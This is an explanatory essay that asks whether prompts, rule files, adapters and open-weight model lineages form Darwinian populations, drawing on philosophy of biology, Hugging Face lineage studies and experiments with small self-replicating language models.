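# Prompts, Adapters, Agent Scaffolds and Code as Darwinian Replicators, Compared with Whole AI Models

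## What makes a population Darwinian, and what the AI artifacts are

Evolution by natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some of its members leave more offspring than others and the offspring take after their parents. Darwin worked the theory out for living things, but it does not depend on DNA or even on life, and people have applied it to machines almost from the start. The English novelist Samuel Butler was speculating about the evolution of machines in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, as Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*

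Recent work on AI often treats the whole system as what evolves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), for instance, adapts the classical mathematics of evolution to AI systems that design their own successors. But people store, copy and edit many parts of an AI product separately. Which come closer to forming a population that natural selection can act on, whole models or the smaller parts around them?

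A two-page text file can tell a coding assistant how to behave in a particular project. Anyone who has the file can copy it in under a second, change a line, and share both versions. By the evening, fifty people may be using it in a dozen wordings, and within a week most of them may have dropped the wordings that worked badly. A frontier model, one of the handful of most capable AI systems at a given time, takes a company months and a great deal of computing power to make. The company usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use it but not copy it. The company can copy its model as exactly as anyone can copy the text file, but the model doesn't compete with many slightly different versions of itself, and new versions take much longer to produce.

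### The parts that people copy

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, and some developers publish their weights for download.

Much of a model's behaviour in use comes from things outside those weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, received before the user's messages, about which product the model serves, what tone to take and what to refuse. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original ones. The common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and its file is far smaller than the model's.

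An agent scaffold, or harness, is the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it act over many steps. The scaffold gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A skill is a shareable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do one kind of task, such as formatting a spreadsheet to a firm's conventions.

Prompts, adapters, agent scaffolds, tool configurations and ordinary program code are all artifacts, meaning parts of an AI system that someone can store and copy separately. The language model that runs a prompt, adapter or scaffold is its host model.

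### Lewontin's recipe and Dawkins's replicator

The usual test for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whom the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. It has three conditions: members of the population vary in their traits, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Lewontin held that these conditions are necessary and sufficient, so in his view any trait that meets them should evolve. The conditions do not require genes or a struggle for life.

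The variation also doesn't have to be random. This matters for prompts and code because nearly every change to them is an attempted improvement by a person or a model. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) explicitly allows such directed variation. Selection can still act when changes are biased towards improvement, though it may explain less of the outcome.

Lewontin's first version, from 1970, was stricter and required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith shows that this is too strict. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone leaves. Similarly, a phrase that helped prompts spread in March will be more common in April, whether or not it still helps.

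"Sufficient" is slightly too strong, because inheritance can counteract selection. Suppose there are four prompts, two of 400 words and two of 200. People make three copies of the long prompts in total and one of the short ones, so selection favours length. But somebody trims one of the long copies to 200 words, so the new generation again has two long prompts and two short ones.

*Evolution and Natural Selection* sets out the Price equation, which separates the two effects. Z is the trait (here, length), and W is each parent's number of copies divided by the average number. The change in the average of Z is Cov(Z, W), the effect of unequal copying, plus E<sub>W</sub>(ΔZ), the average change between parent and copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. In the example, the first term is +50 words and the second is −50. When people edit artifacts as they copy them, the second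 term can be large.

The biologist Richard Dawkins started from the thing copied instead of the population. He called it a replicator and defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Replicators have longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Longevity here means that the pattern lasts through its copies, long after any one physical copy is gone.

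Natural selection does not require replicators in this strict sense. The encyclopedia gives an example with two parents, of sizes 0.75 and 1. The smaller has three offspring that average 0.85, and the larger has four that average 0.9. Only two of the seven offspring match their parent exactly. The parents differ by 0.25 but their families' averages differ by only 0.05, so heritability is 0.2. The average size still rises, from 0.875 to about 0.879. Faithful copying is therefore a powerful special case, and the one that stored files fit best.

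Dawkins also proposed that human culture has replicators, which he called memes, such as tunes and ideas that pass from person to person by imitation. He admitted that his case was weak on fidelity, since people alter what they imitate. A prompt stored in a file can be copied word for word, but the copies may not have the same effect.

### A test that comes in degrees

Lewontin's conditions let in a great deal, and they say little about whether the resulting evolution will amount to anything. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a graded one. A Darwinian population is any collection of things "that has the capacity to undergo evolution by natural selection", in the definition that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from the book. Some are paradigm cases, which show all the features clearly, and others are marginal.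 Five of his parameters matter for AI artifacts:

- fidelity of heredity (H), or how reliably offspring take after their parents;
- abundance of variation (V);
- competition for places in the next generation (α), which Abrantes, in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, defines as the degree to which one member's reproductive success affects another's;
- smoothness of the fitness landscape (C);
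- dependence of success on intrinsic traits (S).

Godfrey-Smith's measures for these parameters are crude, as Burian notes in his review *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2010), so they can't give a population of prompts a precise score. The parameters still let us compare populations and see where a weak case falls short.

Fidelity has to be high because selection can only build on what survives copying. Suppose a prompt with a useful line is copied 10% more often than its rivals, but one copy in ten loses the line. While the line is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it becomes rarer even though it helps. The biologist George Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, required the selective bias to be several or many times the rate at which the hereditary information changes on its own. Below some level of fidelity, called the error threshold,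 adaptations are lost faster than they accumulate.

How accurate copying must be depends on how strong selection is. The encyclopedia's awkward case is the immune system. When the body meets an infection, the genes for its antibodies mutate at very high rates, and the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply. This process works because selection is strong enough to match the high mutation rate.

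Perfect copying would also be a problem because, without new variants, selection stops once the best existing one has taken over. DNA copying is close to perfect. According to Boudry and Friederich, its raw error rate is about one letter in 100,000, and proofreading and repair generally reduce that to no more than one in ten billion. Godfrey-Smith estimates that a dividing human cell still picks up about 1.8 single-letter mutations, because it has some six billion letters to copy. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation.

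Digital artifacts also combine faithful copying with variation, but in a different way. Copying is exact for practical purposes, and variation comes from people and models who edit the file between copies. A population can therefore have both high fidelity and plenty of variation, as long as most copies are unedited or only slightly edited. However, Godfrey-Smith warned about culture in general that the Darwinian pattern disappears once people draw on too many sources and rework them too cleverly. If someone reads ten system prompts and then writes an eleventh, the new text may owe a little to each of the ten but has no clear parent, so its H is low.

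Competition is harder to judge. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) develops Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition is a core attribute of paradigm Darwinian populations. Two system prompts for the same product compete fully, because the product normally runs under one of them at a time. Two adapters on a download site barely compete, because storage is cheap and the site can keep both. Any competition between them is for users' attention.

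Selection can improve an artifact step by step if the fitness landscape is smooth, meaning that a small change to the artifact makes a small difference to how often people copy it. On a rugged landscape, changing a single word or digit may ruin the artifact, and the population gets stuck on a mediocre version.

Success depends on intrinsic traits when people copy a prompt for its wording or code for how well it runs. If they copy it because a famous account posted it or a website listed it first, its success over other variants is closer to luck, which biologists call drift.

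### Copying with someone else's machinery

A prompt cannot copy itself, and it does nothing until a model reads it. This dependence alone is not a good reason to exclude prompts from evolutionary theory, because much of what evolves in nature also depends on outside help.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, classifies reproducers by the machinery that reproduces them. A bacterium is a simple reproducer: it takes energy and raw materials from outside but uses its own copying machinery. A human being is a collective reproducer, made of cells that can themselves reproduce. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, which rely on machinery outside themselves to be copied. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, animal and plant cells contain mitochondria, which descend from once independent bacteria and retain remnants of their ability to reproduce.

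In this scheme every AI artifact counts as a scaffolded reproducer, including a model's weights on a disk. The term is unrelated to agent scaffolds, which are software around a model, and the two meanings are best kept apart. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* uses the overlap in wording to raise the question of whether there are also agents that reach their goals only through machinery that is not their own.

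Needing a host does not disqualify any of these artifacts as replicators, because it would also disqualify genes, the standard example. Genes replicate only with the aid of elaborate molecular machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point in reply to some critics of Dawkins, who objected that a strand of DNA on a glass slide does nothing. It adds that no biologist ever thought DNA could replicate unaided.

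Retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, are a clearer example. The infected cell builds both the genetic material and the protein coat of each new virus particle, and no matter passes from the old particle to the new except by accident. The philosopher James Griesemer has argued that true reproduction requires material to pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses pass on small variations reliably, evolve, and belong "among the paradigm cases".

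Files reproduce in the same purely formal way, and they change medium as they are copied. A prompt may go from a web page to a screenshot to a version someone retypes. Daniel Dennett raised a similar case with Godfrey-Smith in the review symposium Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. In this hypothetical case, a couple have their genomes sequenced, a computer shuffles the two sequences as sperm and egg would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and grows a child from it. Both philosophers agreed that the child is the couple's offspring, but for different reasons. Dennett thinks the case shows that heredity is fundamentally the transmission of information, while Godfrey-Smith thinks what matters is that structure reappears in a new generation. The dispute makes no practical difference for a prompt or an adapter, because on either view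 a chain of copies through different media is a line of descent.

The comparison with viruses misleads in one respect. The same cell copies a virus and carries out its instructions, but with a prompt, people and computers usually copy the file while the host model turns it into behaviour. So a host can run a prompt a million times without any more people getting a copy, and a prompt can spread widely among people who never run it.

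Identical copies of a prompt count as separate members of a population. The ecologist Daniel Janzen once argued that all the genetically identical dandelions from one seed form a single scattered plant, so their spread is growth and not reproduction. By that reasoning, a thousand identical copies of a prompt would be one large prompt. Godfrey-Smith rejects this view because it would exclude clear cases of natural selection in bacteria. If one of two strains in a dish increases because it can cope with a toxin, that is natural selection, but it would not count as such if division without mutation were only growth.

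Saving an edited file over the old one only replaces one thing with another, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. Godfrey-Smith points out that when things are replaced without multiplying, they can differ in fitness only if some leave no successor, which shrinks the population. Selection among variants requires people to keep and pass on more than one.

### The file and what it does

Identical copies of a prompt can produce different behavior. A prompt that gets terse, careful answers from the model it was written for may get something else from a different model or a later version of the same one. Even on a single model, answers usually vary between runs because most systems pick words partly at random. An adapter is tied even more closely to its model, because its numbers are adjustments to one specific set of weights.

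A copy thus has two kinds of fidelity: fidelity of the file, which is how closely it matches the original's text, code or numbers, and fidelity of the effect, which is how closely it makes a model behave as the original did. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a colleague who rewrites a prompt from memory may change every sentence and keep the behaviour intact.

This difficulty is a general one in the philosophy of biology. Whether an offspring is "the same" as its parent depends on how finely one describes the pair, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has a principled way to choose the level of detail. The problem is worst in culture, which is transmitted through several channels at once. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) argues that models of culture as a process of selection have left out the constructive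 side of transmission, which may be critical. People who adopt an idea partly rebuild it in their own minds, and a host model does something comparable each time it runs a prompt.

For AI artifacts the choice of grain is less arbitrary than it is for ideas, because copying the file and reproducing its effect play different roles. People copy the file, often because of its effect, and selection can improve an artifact only when the copied file also produces that effect for the next user. Heritability gives a way to measure this. For a set of prompts, one can record how often each succeeds at some task for its first user and for the people who copied it, then plot the copies' success rates against the originals' and take the slope of the line. A slope near 1 means that better prompts have better copies. A slope near 0 means that the advantage is lost even though the text is copied intact. The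 slope should be steep if everyone uses the same host model, but it may flatten if the same files are used with a dozen different models, even when every copy is exact.

### Why turnover matters

Lewontin's recipe measures fitness by the number of offspring, without accounting for how long reproduction takes. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper shows the problem with a case in which every individual of types A and B splits into two, but A takes one day and B takes two. Each individual has two offspring, so neither type is fitter by Lewontin's measure. Yet A multiplies by 2 every day and B only by √2, about 1.41. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 individuals and one B has become 32.

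Speed also decides how long an ordinary advantage takes to show. The simplest model of selection, the replicator dynamics, assumes a large population in which two types copy themselves exactly and in step. Let *p* be the share of type A, and let W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> be the average numbers of copies that each A and each B leaves. After one round the share of A is

*p′* = *p*W<sub>A</sub> / (*p*W<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)W<sub>B</sub>).

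The formula is easier to use with odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), because each round multiplies the odds by W<sub>A</sub>/W<sub>B</sub>. If people copy one variant of a prompt 10% more often than its rivals, the multiplier is 1.1. The variant's odds are 1 to 99 at a share of 1% and even at 50%, so going from 1% to 50% takes *n* rounds, where 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 99. That gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.

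Forty-eight rounds take a little over eleven months at one round a week, but 24 years at two rounds a year, which is closer to the pace of something large and costly.

Slow turnover matters less when selection is stronger. A variant that doubled its odds each round would need only seven rounds, or three and a half years at two rounds a year, and a company that replaces its old model entirely is selecting more strongly than that. The prompt turns over quickly, but its 10% advantage must last for all 48 weeks, and in that time a developer may well replace the host model on which the advantage depends.

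The same three questions therefore apply to each kind of artifact, including whole models. How faithfully do people and machines copy both its file and its effect? How much do the versions in circulation differ? How soon does one round of copying and selection follow the last?

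## Whole models as the case for comparison

Very few organisations can train a frontier model, and none of them trains many. The research group Epoch AI counts notable models by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It estimates that the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the trend continues, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A large training run doesn't guarantee a capable model, so these counts are only a rough guide to the number of frontier models, but they suggest it is in the tens.

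Cost limits how many whole models are trained. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data, puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That figure covers only the hardware and energy for the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of this spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their figures when they prepared to sell shares.

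A company tries out many of its model variants on its own computers, and the public never sees them. It carries forward mostly a recipe of code, data and settings from those experiments, so even whole models descend partly through smaller artifacts.

Leading companies usually release a new top model every few months. At one release every four months, the 48 rounds that a variant with a 10% advantage needs to go from 1% to 50% would take 16 years. Releases are more frequent if one counts every developer. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable open-weight models released in the 29 days from 16 June to 14 July. But those 15 range from a small speech model to one with 952 billion parameters. They belong to many separate lines, and most of them do not replace one another.

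A company that retires version 5 for version 6 is also only replacing one thing with another, like the caterpillar and the butterfly.

### What a new frontier model inherits

Companies keep most of the details of training secret, but a new pre-training run normally starts from random weights, so none of the old model's weights pass to the new one. Staff also have to do a lot of design work for each new model. A 2024 Epoch AI study estimated that research staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, and hardware for 47–67%.

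Models inherit partly through text, because developers train new models partly on what older models write. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data used to align a frontier model was synthetic. Architectures, the wiring plans of networks, also descend from earlier ones. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) treats each change to an architecture as a mutation and compares the effects with those of mutations in organisms from viruses to humans. In both architectures and organisms, the better optimised a system already is, the larger the share of changes that harm it. The paper also predicted that young architectures would tolerate more changes without harm, but its test on 38 changes to one recent family gave a mixed result.

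However, an architecture is an idea that any company can take from a published paper. A frontier model built on it may also use data from the company's previous model, a training method from a competitor and code from a public library. Godfrey-Smith expected the Darwinian pattern to disappear in this situation.

One can still build a theory in which models are the units that evolve. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) asks which distinctions about the world a model has to keep to predict text well. If model lines have heredity, variation and selection, competition between them favours models that keep the distinctions their tasks require. Dalla Riva tested the mathematics on very small models, trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Dalla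 Riva presents the argument as conditional and states that it does not aim to model frontier systems. Whether real model lines meet the three conditions is a separate, empirical question, which also matters for Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection.

### Family trees of open-weight models

Open-weight models come much closer to meeting the conditions. Anyone can download one, fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and upload the result. People mostly do this on the website Hugging Face, where the number of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the site's summer report. Large companies work this way too. In the same months, American developers made most of their open models above 100 billion parameters by fine-tuning,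 compressing or converting Chinese ones.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can tag it with its base model and the way they derived it, such as fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), adding an adapter or merging with other models. Following the tags from child to parent gives a tree. The tree of IBM's granite-3.1, for example, contains 147 models in five generations. The original has 18 direct children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

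Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing their metadata, the structured text that records each model's licence, languages, task and other tags. They treated this text as the model's DNA and scored pairs of models by the terms they shared, giving rare terms more weight. They left out quantizations and adapters, which seldom have descendants, and merges, which have more than one parent.

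Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and resemblance fell as the number of generations between two models grew. Lewontin's second condition, family resemblance, therefore holds at least for the metadata. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. That would be strange in an asexual organism with random mutations, because two sets of mutations separate siblings from each other and only one separates a child from its parent.

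Suppose each child independently changes some trait with probability *u*, always to the same new value. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − *u*. Two siblings match if both keep the old value or both take the new one, which has probability (1 − *u*)² + *u*². Siblings therefore match each other more often than they match their parent only when *u* is above one half. If *u* is 80%, a child matches its parent 20% of the time and its sibling 68% of the time. If *u* is 15%, the figures are 85% and 74.5%, so children match their parent more often than each other, as is usual.

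Licences changed in 15% of the cases and tasks in 23%, so neither would produce the sibling effect if it changed at that rate in every family. The effect may come from families in which nearly everyone makes the same change, or from text that training software writes into the record automatically, but these are guesses.

Individual traits moved in consistent directions. Licences changed from restrictive ones, such as those Google and Meta wrote for their Gemma and Llama models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences fits 84% of all the licence changes. Lists of supported languages shrank, usually towards English alone. Documentation also got shorter, with a parent's description page on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had pages containing a phrase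 such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues call these trends drift, though not in the biologist's sense, and attribute them to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. But in the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the second term, which covers altered copies. The first term is selection, and measuring it would require knowing whether models with permissive licences leave more derivatives than models with restrictive ones. If every model had exactly one child, the same trend in licences could appear without selection.

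Whole models certainly differ in reproductive success. According to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives by the summer of 2026, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined, and were gaining 180 to 210 a day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Some of these are near-copies in another file format. *The ATOM Report* (2026) excludes such re-uploads and counts only derivatives with more than five downloads.

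Qwen's success is harder to explain. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, lists regular releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence. The sizes and licence are properties of the models, but Alibaba sets the release schedule. Downloads are an even less certain guide to fitness. Only one model was in both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked, and 13 of the 25 most downloaded dated from 2022. A download makes an exact copy, and it adds a new variant only if someone changes the copy and passes it on.

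Most lines of descent are short. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. The deepest lines that Laufer and colleagues found had nearly 40 generations. Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022, and a line that reached this depth between then and mid-2025 averaged about one generation a month.

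All of this depends on what uploaders declare. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important metadata field missing or wrong. Researchers are also trying to infer descent without these declarations, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the collection. That is unlikely on a public site, where developers can keep their intermediate versions private. A fine-tuned model also starts from its parent's weights, while its licence is only a label in the metadata, so it may inherit its parent's behaviour more faithfully than the licence.

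Open models can also recombine. Gilestro likens merging the weights of several trained models to sexual reproduction. In his experiments, merging language models with different specialities produced offspring that outperformed every parent. Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents, because averaging diluted what each did best. Models that had learned conflicting conventions could no longer merge, much as separate species cannot interbreed.

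### Models that produce their own offspring

People create the variation among models on Hugging Face. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether a language model could reproduce and generate its own heritable variation.

The easiest way to reproduce a model is to copy its weight file. The copies are identical, so selection has no variation to act on. However many copies are made, and however quickly, the lineage does not evolve unless something changes the file.

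Hintze therefore tried an indirect route, based on John von Neumann's analysis of self-reproducing machines. Such a machine needs a description of itself, which it both follows to build its offspring and copies into the offspring. Hintze's description, or genome, is a string of 1,791 bytes written by the language model Claude Opus 5.5. Running the string as a program trains a new, very small model to write out the same string. The new model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

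Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. The exact copies numbered 14, 15 and 14. The other 17 offspring could not reproduce, because nearly every byte of the genome was working code and almost any change broke it. This is an extreme case of a rugged fitness landscape. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the model copies but the computer never executes, so mutations there could survive. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.". All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

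Selection needs mutations that have an effect without being fatal. For the next experiment, Hintze moved the training settings into 48 short lines that an error could disable without stopping the program. He started with a deliberately poor copier that produced exact copies only 5.5% of the time. A hundred of these competed under a fixed computing budget. For three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 were viable. By generation 16, 92% of offspring were exact copies, and all 88 viable members carried the same two mutations. Each mutation had deleted a line break, disabling two settings, and this happened to make the model learn its genome better.

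The outcome depended on what counted as success. In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its offspring replicated very fast and took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also gave some genomes extra content to carry. One included a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple game of catching falling blocks, and only the game score counted. The line reached a perfect score in 107 steps. A mechanism that varied the table much more than the rest of the genome helped, because most offspring could try a new strategy and still reproduce. Another line carried 100 facts that had no effect on success, and 26 of them had mutated after 300 steps. These were single lines in which the best child became the next parent, so they show adaptation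 and decay but not the competition of a full population.

### Why a lineage may stop mutating

A further experiment used the models' weights as the genome. Each model wrote a controller for the same game and a program that copied the model's weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The average score of viable members rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it.

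Twelve populations at that rate independently stopped mutating and survived as a result. In each, an error turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, so the program skipped it and made exact copies from then on.

If 30% of a line's copies carry a fatal mutation, close to the rate for Hintze's first genome, a rival that makes only perfect copies leaves 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many viable offspring. The rival's share rises from 1% to 50% in about 13 rounds. Selection acts on the offspring that survive now, even if mutation might have led to something better later. Living things cannot reach a mutation rate of zero, because accurate copying takes time and energy and selection is too weak to remove the last few errors. A computer can copy a file perfectly using very little time or energy, so nothing stops the mutation rate from falling to zero.

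Hintze tried to solve the problem by giving every child identical to its parent a fitness of zero, but all 80 further populations died out.

### The cost of teaching a real model

These models had at most about 1.2 million parameters and had learned little besides their own genome. A useful model would also have to pass on what else it has learned. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, which is among the smallest pre-trained language models at 600 million parameters, by training a new model with random weights on text that the parent generated.

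The process used 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of such text and took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, which cost $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. The child copied the genome almost perfectly, but on seven standard tests it scored only about a third as far above chance as its parent did. Training a better child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a population of 100 on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. Qwen3-0.6B could not have written the genome itself. The smallest model that wrote a working one had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many.

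Hintze measured the loss over one generation, and Gilestro modelled it over many. If each generation learns from *n* samples of the last one's output, the expected diversity *H* after *t* generations is *H*<sub>0</sub>(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup>, the standard formula for genetic drift. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations, and rare items tend to go first. In the same model, including one real sample per generation preserves about two thirds of the original diversity, and including ten preserves about 95%, however much generated text surrounds them. Rare facts need many more real samples, because an item that appears once in 10,000 real samples has only about a 63% chance of turning up in a generation that includes 10,000 of them.

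### Where whole models fall short

Whole models can be copied with high fidelity. A copy of a weight file is exact, and it behaves like the original when run with the same software and settings, because the weights contain most of what determines the behaviour. A prompt's effect, by contrast, depends on a host model that someone else may replace.

Frontier models don't meet the Darwinian requirements for variation, turnover and parentage. A company may run thousands of copies of its model, and more if customers prefer it to a rival's, so copying does respond to success. But the copies are identical, and the next model is built anew from many sources. Competition between a few dozen such products can decide which ones survive without the gradual accumulation of small inherited improvements that makes natural selection powerful.

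Open-weight families, by contrast, meet Lewontin's conditions at least roughly. Most models have a clear parent, there are plenty of variants, some models have far more offspring than others, and the deepest lineages have gone through dozens of generations. The families are weaker on the features that separate paradigm cases from marginal ones. New models don't have to displace old ones, which can stay on the site indefinitely. Most lineages end after a generation or two, and a model's success may depend as much on its publisher as on its weights.

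Hintze would hesitate to call even a self-sustaining version of this Darwinian. *Self-Replicating Language Models* leaves only one method untested, in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquire. People on Hugging Face already do the same thing by hand. Directed changes like these do not rule out natural selection, but nobody has yet measured whether the descendants of open models keep the advantages that got their parents copied. What they can inherit is also limited, because none of 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its training data. Developers who build on these models can modify the finished weights, but they cannot change one part of the recipe and train the model again.

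## System prompts, rule files and jailbreak prompts passed between users

A prompt consists entirely of its text, so there is no hidden recipe behind it. Many system prompts are written into program code. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found 95,806 places where Python programs build a prompt, in 51,393 repositories (each holding one project's files and their history) on GitHub, a site where developers keep and share their projects.

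Coding agents also read rule files, which contain instructions and which developers place in a project under a name the agent looks for. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, several competing tools read AGENTS.md, and the AI code editor Cursor reads .cursorrules or a folder of smaller files. The tool gives the text to the model in every session, so the file works like a system prompt for the project.

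These files are now common. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active repositories on 16 October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (2025), collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories that already used coding agents.

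### How much people copy

Zarzycki searched for paragraphs of at least 80 characters that appeared word for word in the files of three or more owners. Only 3.4% of projects with instructions contained such a paragraph, and 1.0% had a file that nearly duplicated another owner's.

Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, compared single lines and got a much higher figure. In the Cursor rules of 401 repositories, 28.7% of lines were exact duplicates. When projects that completely duplicated another were left out, the average was 16.3%, and in the top ten projects the share was above 96%. The 28.7% figure probably overstates copying, since two people can write the same short line by coincidence. Zarzycki's 3.4% probably understates it, because the test misses a copied paragraph if someone changes one word.

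Copying is also modest in public collections of prompts. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, examined 24,800 prompts in 92 repositories and classed 10.1% as exact duplicates. Most of the duplicates were within a single repository, while 661 copies of 260 prompts were found across repositories.

Developers report more copying than these searches find. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 99 developers how they create rules, allowing more than one answer. Of the respondents, 38% said they copy and modify rules from other projects or templates, 72% said they refine rules drafted by an AI, and 35% said they write rules from scratch. A search for identical text misses copies that have been edited.

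Some lines spread along with the software they describe. Jiang and Nam found that the project Papermark had copied a line from Trigger.dev, a software library it uses, telling the agent which version of the library to call. Such a line is useful only to projects that use the library, so its spread depends on the library's popularity as much as on its wording. Software can also insert a line without anyone copying it. In 44 projects in Zarzycki's census, the web framework Next.js had added a warning that its functions may differ from what the model learned in training.

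### One rule in two versions

Two of these studies print excerpts from what looks like the same rule. Cai and colleagues took theirs from cursor.directory, a community site for sharing rules, where it was used for phone app projects. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) includes an excerpt from one for web projects.

Both excerpts open with "You are an expert in TypeScript" (a programming language), followed by a list of other tools. Both then have the same two lines, in the same order, under a heading on code style and structure. One is "Write concise, technical TypeScript code with accurate examples," and the other is an instruction to use a functional style without classes.

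In the list of tools, the phone version names React Native, Expo and mobile interface design, while the web version names Node.js, React and Tailwind. After the shared lines, the phone excerpt gives performance advice on Expo's loading screens, and the web excerpt gives a preferred style for file names. Somebody kept the general advice and replaced the parts specific to one kind of project.

Two people are very unlikely to have independently written the same pair of sentences under the same heading, so the two versions almost certainly share an ancestor. The excerpts don't show which is older, or whether one descends from the other.

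### How people edit prompts

Estimates of how often people edit rule files depend heavily on which projects a study samples. Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 .cursorrules files and found that 67.3% had never changed after creation. In Zarzycki's census, people had edited 81.8% of the instructions. Zarzycki chose popular, active projects, whereas 68.5% of the repositories in Sun and colleagues' study had only one contributor and many looked like experiments. Among projects that revised their Cursor rules, Jiang and Nam found an average of 16 days between edits.

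Sixteen days is a short interval between revisions, but it isn't a generation time, because a project that edits its own file adds no new member to the population. A new generation requires another project to copy the text, and these studies did not measure how long that takes.

Edits are often small, and additions are the most common kind. Half of the edits to .cursorrules files touched fewer than ten lines. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) followed prompts in the code of 243 repositories and classified 1,463 edits in 1,262 changed prompts. Additions made up 30.1%, changes of meaning 25.5%, rewordings that kept the meaning 17.4%, and removals 8.8%. The rest were mostly changes to formatting and spelling.

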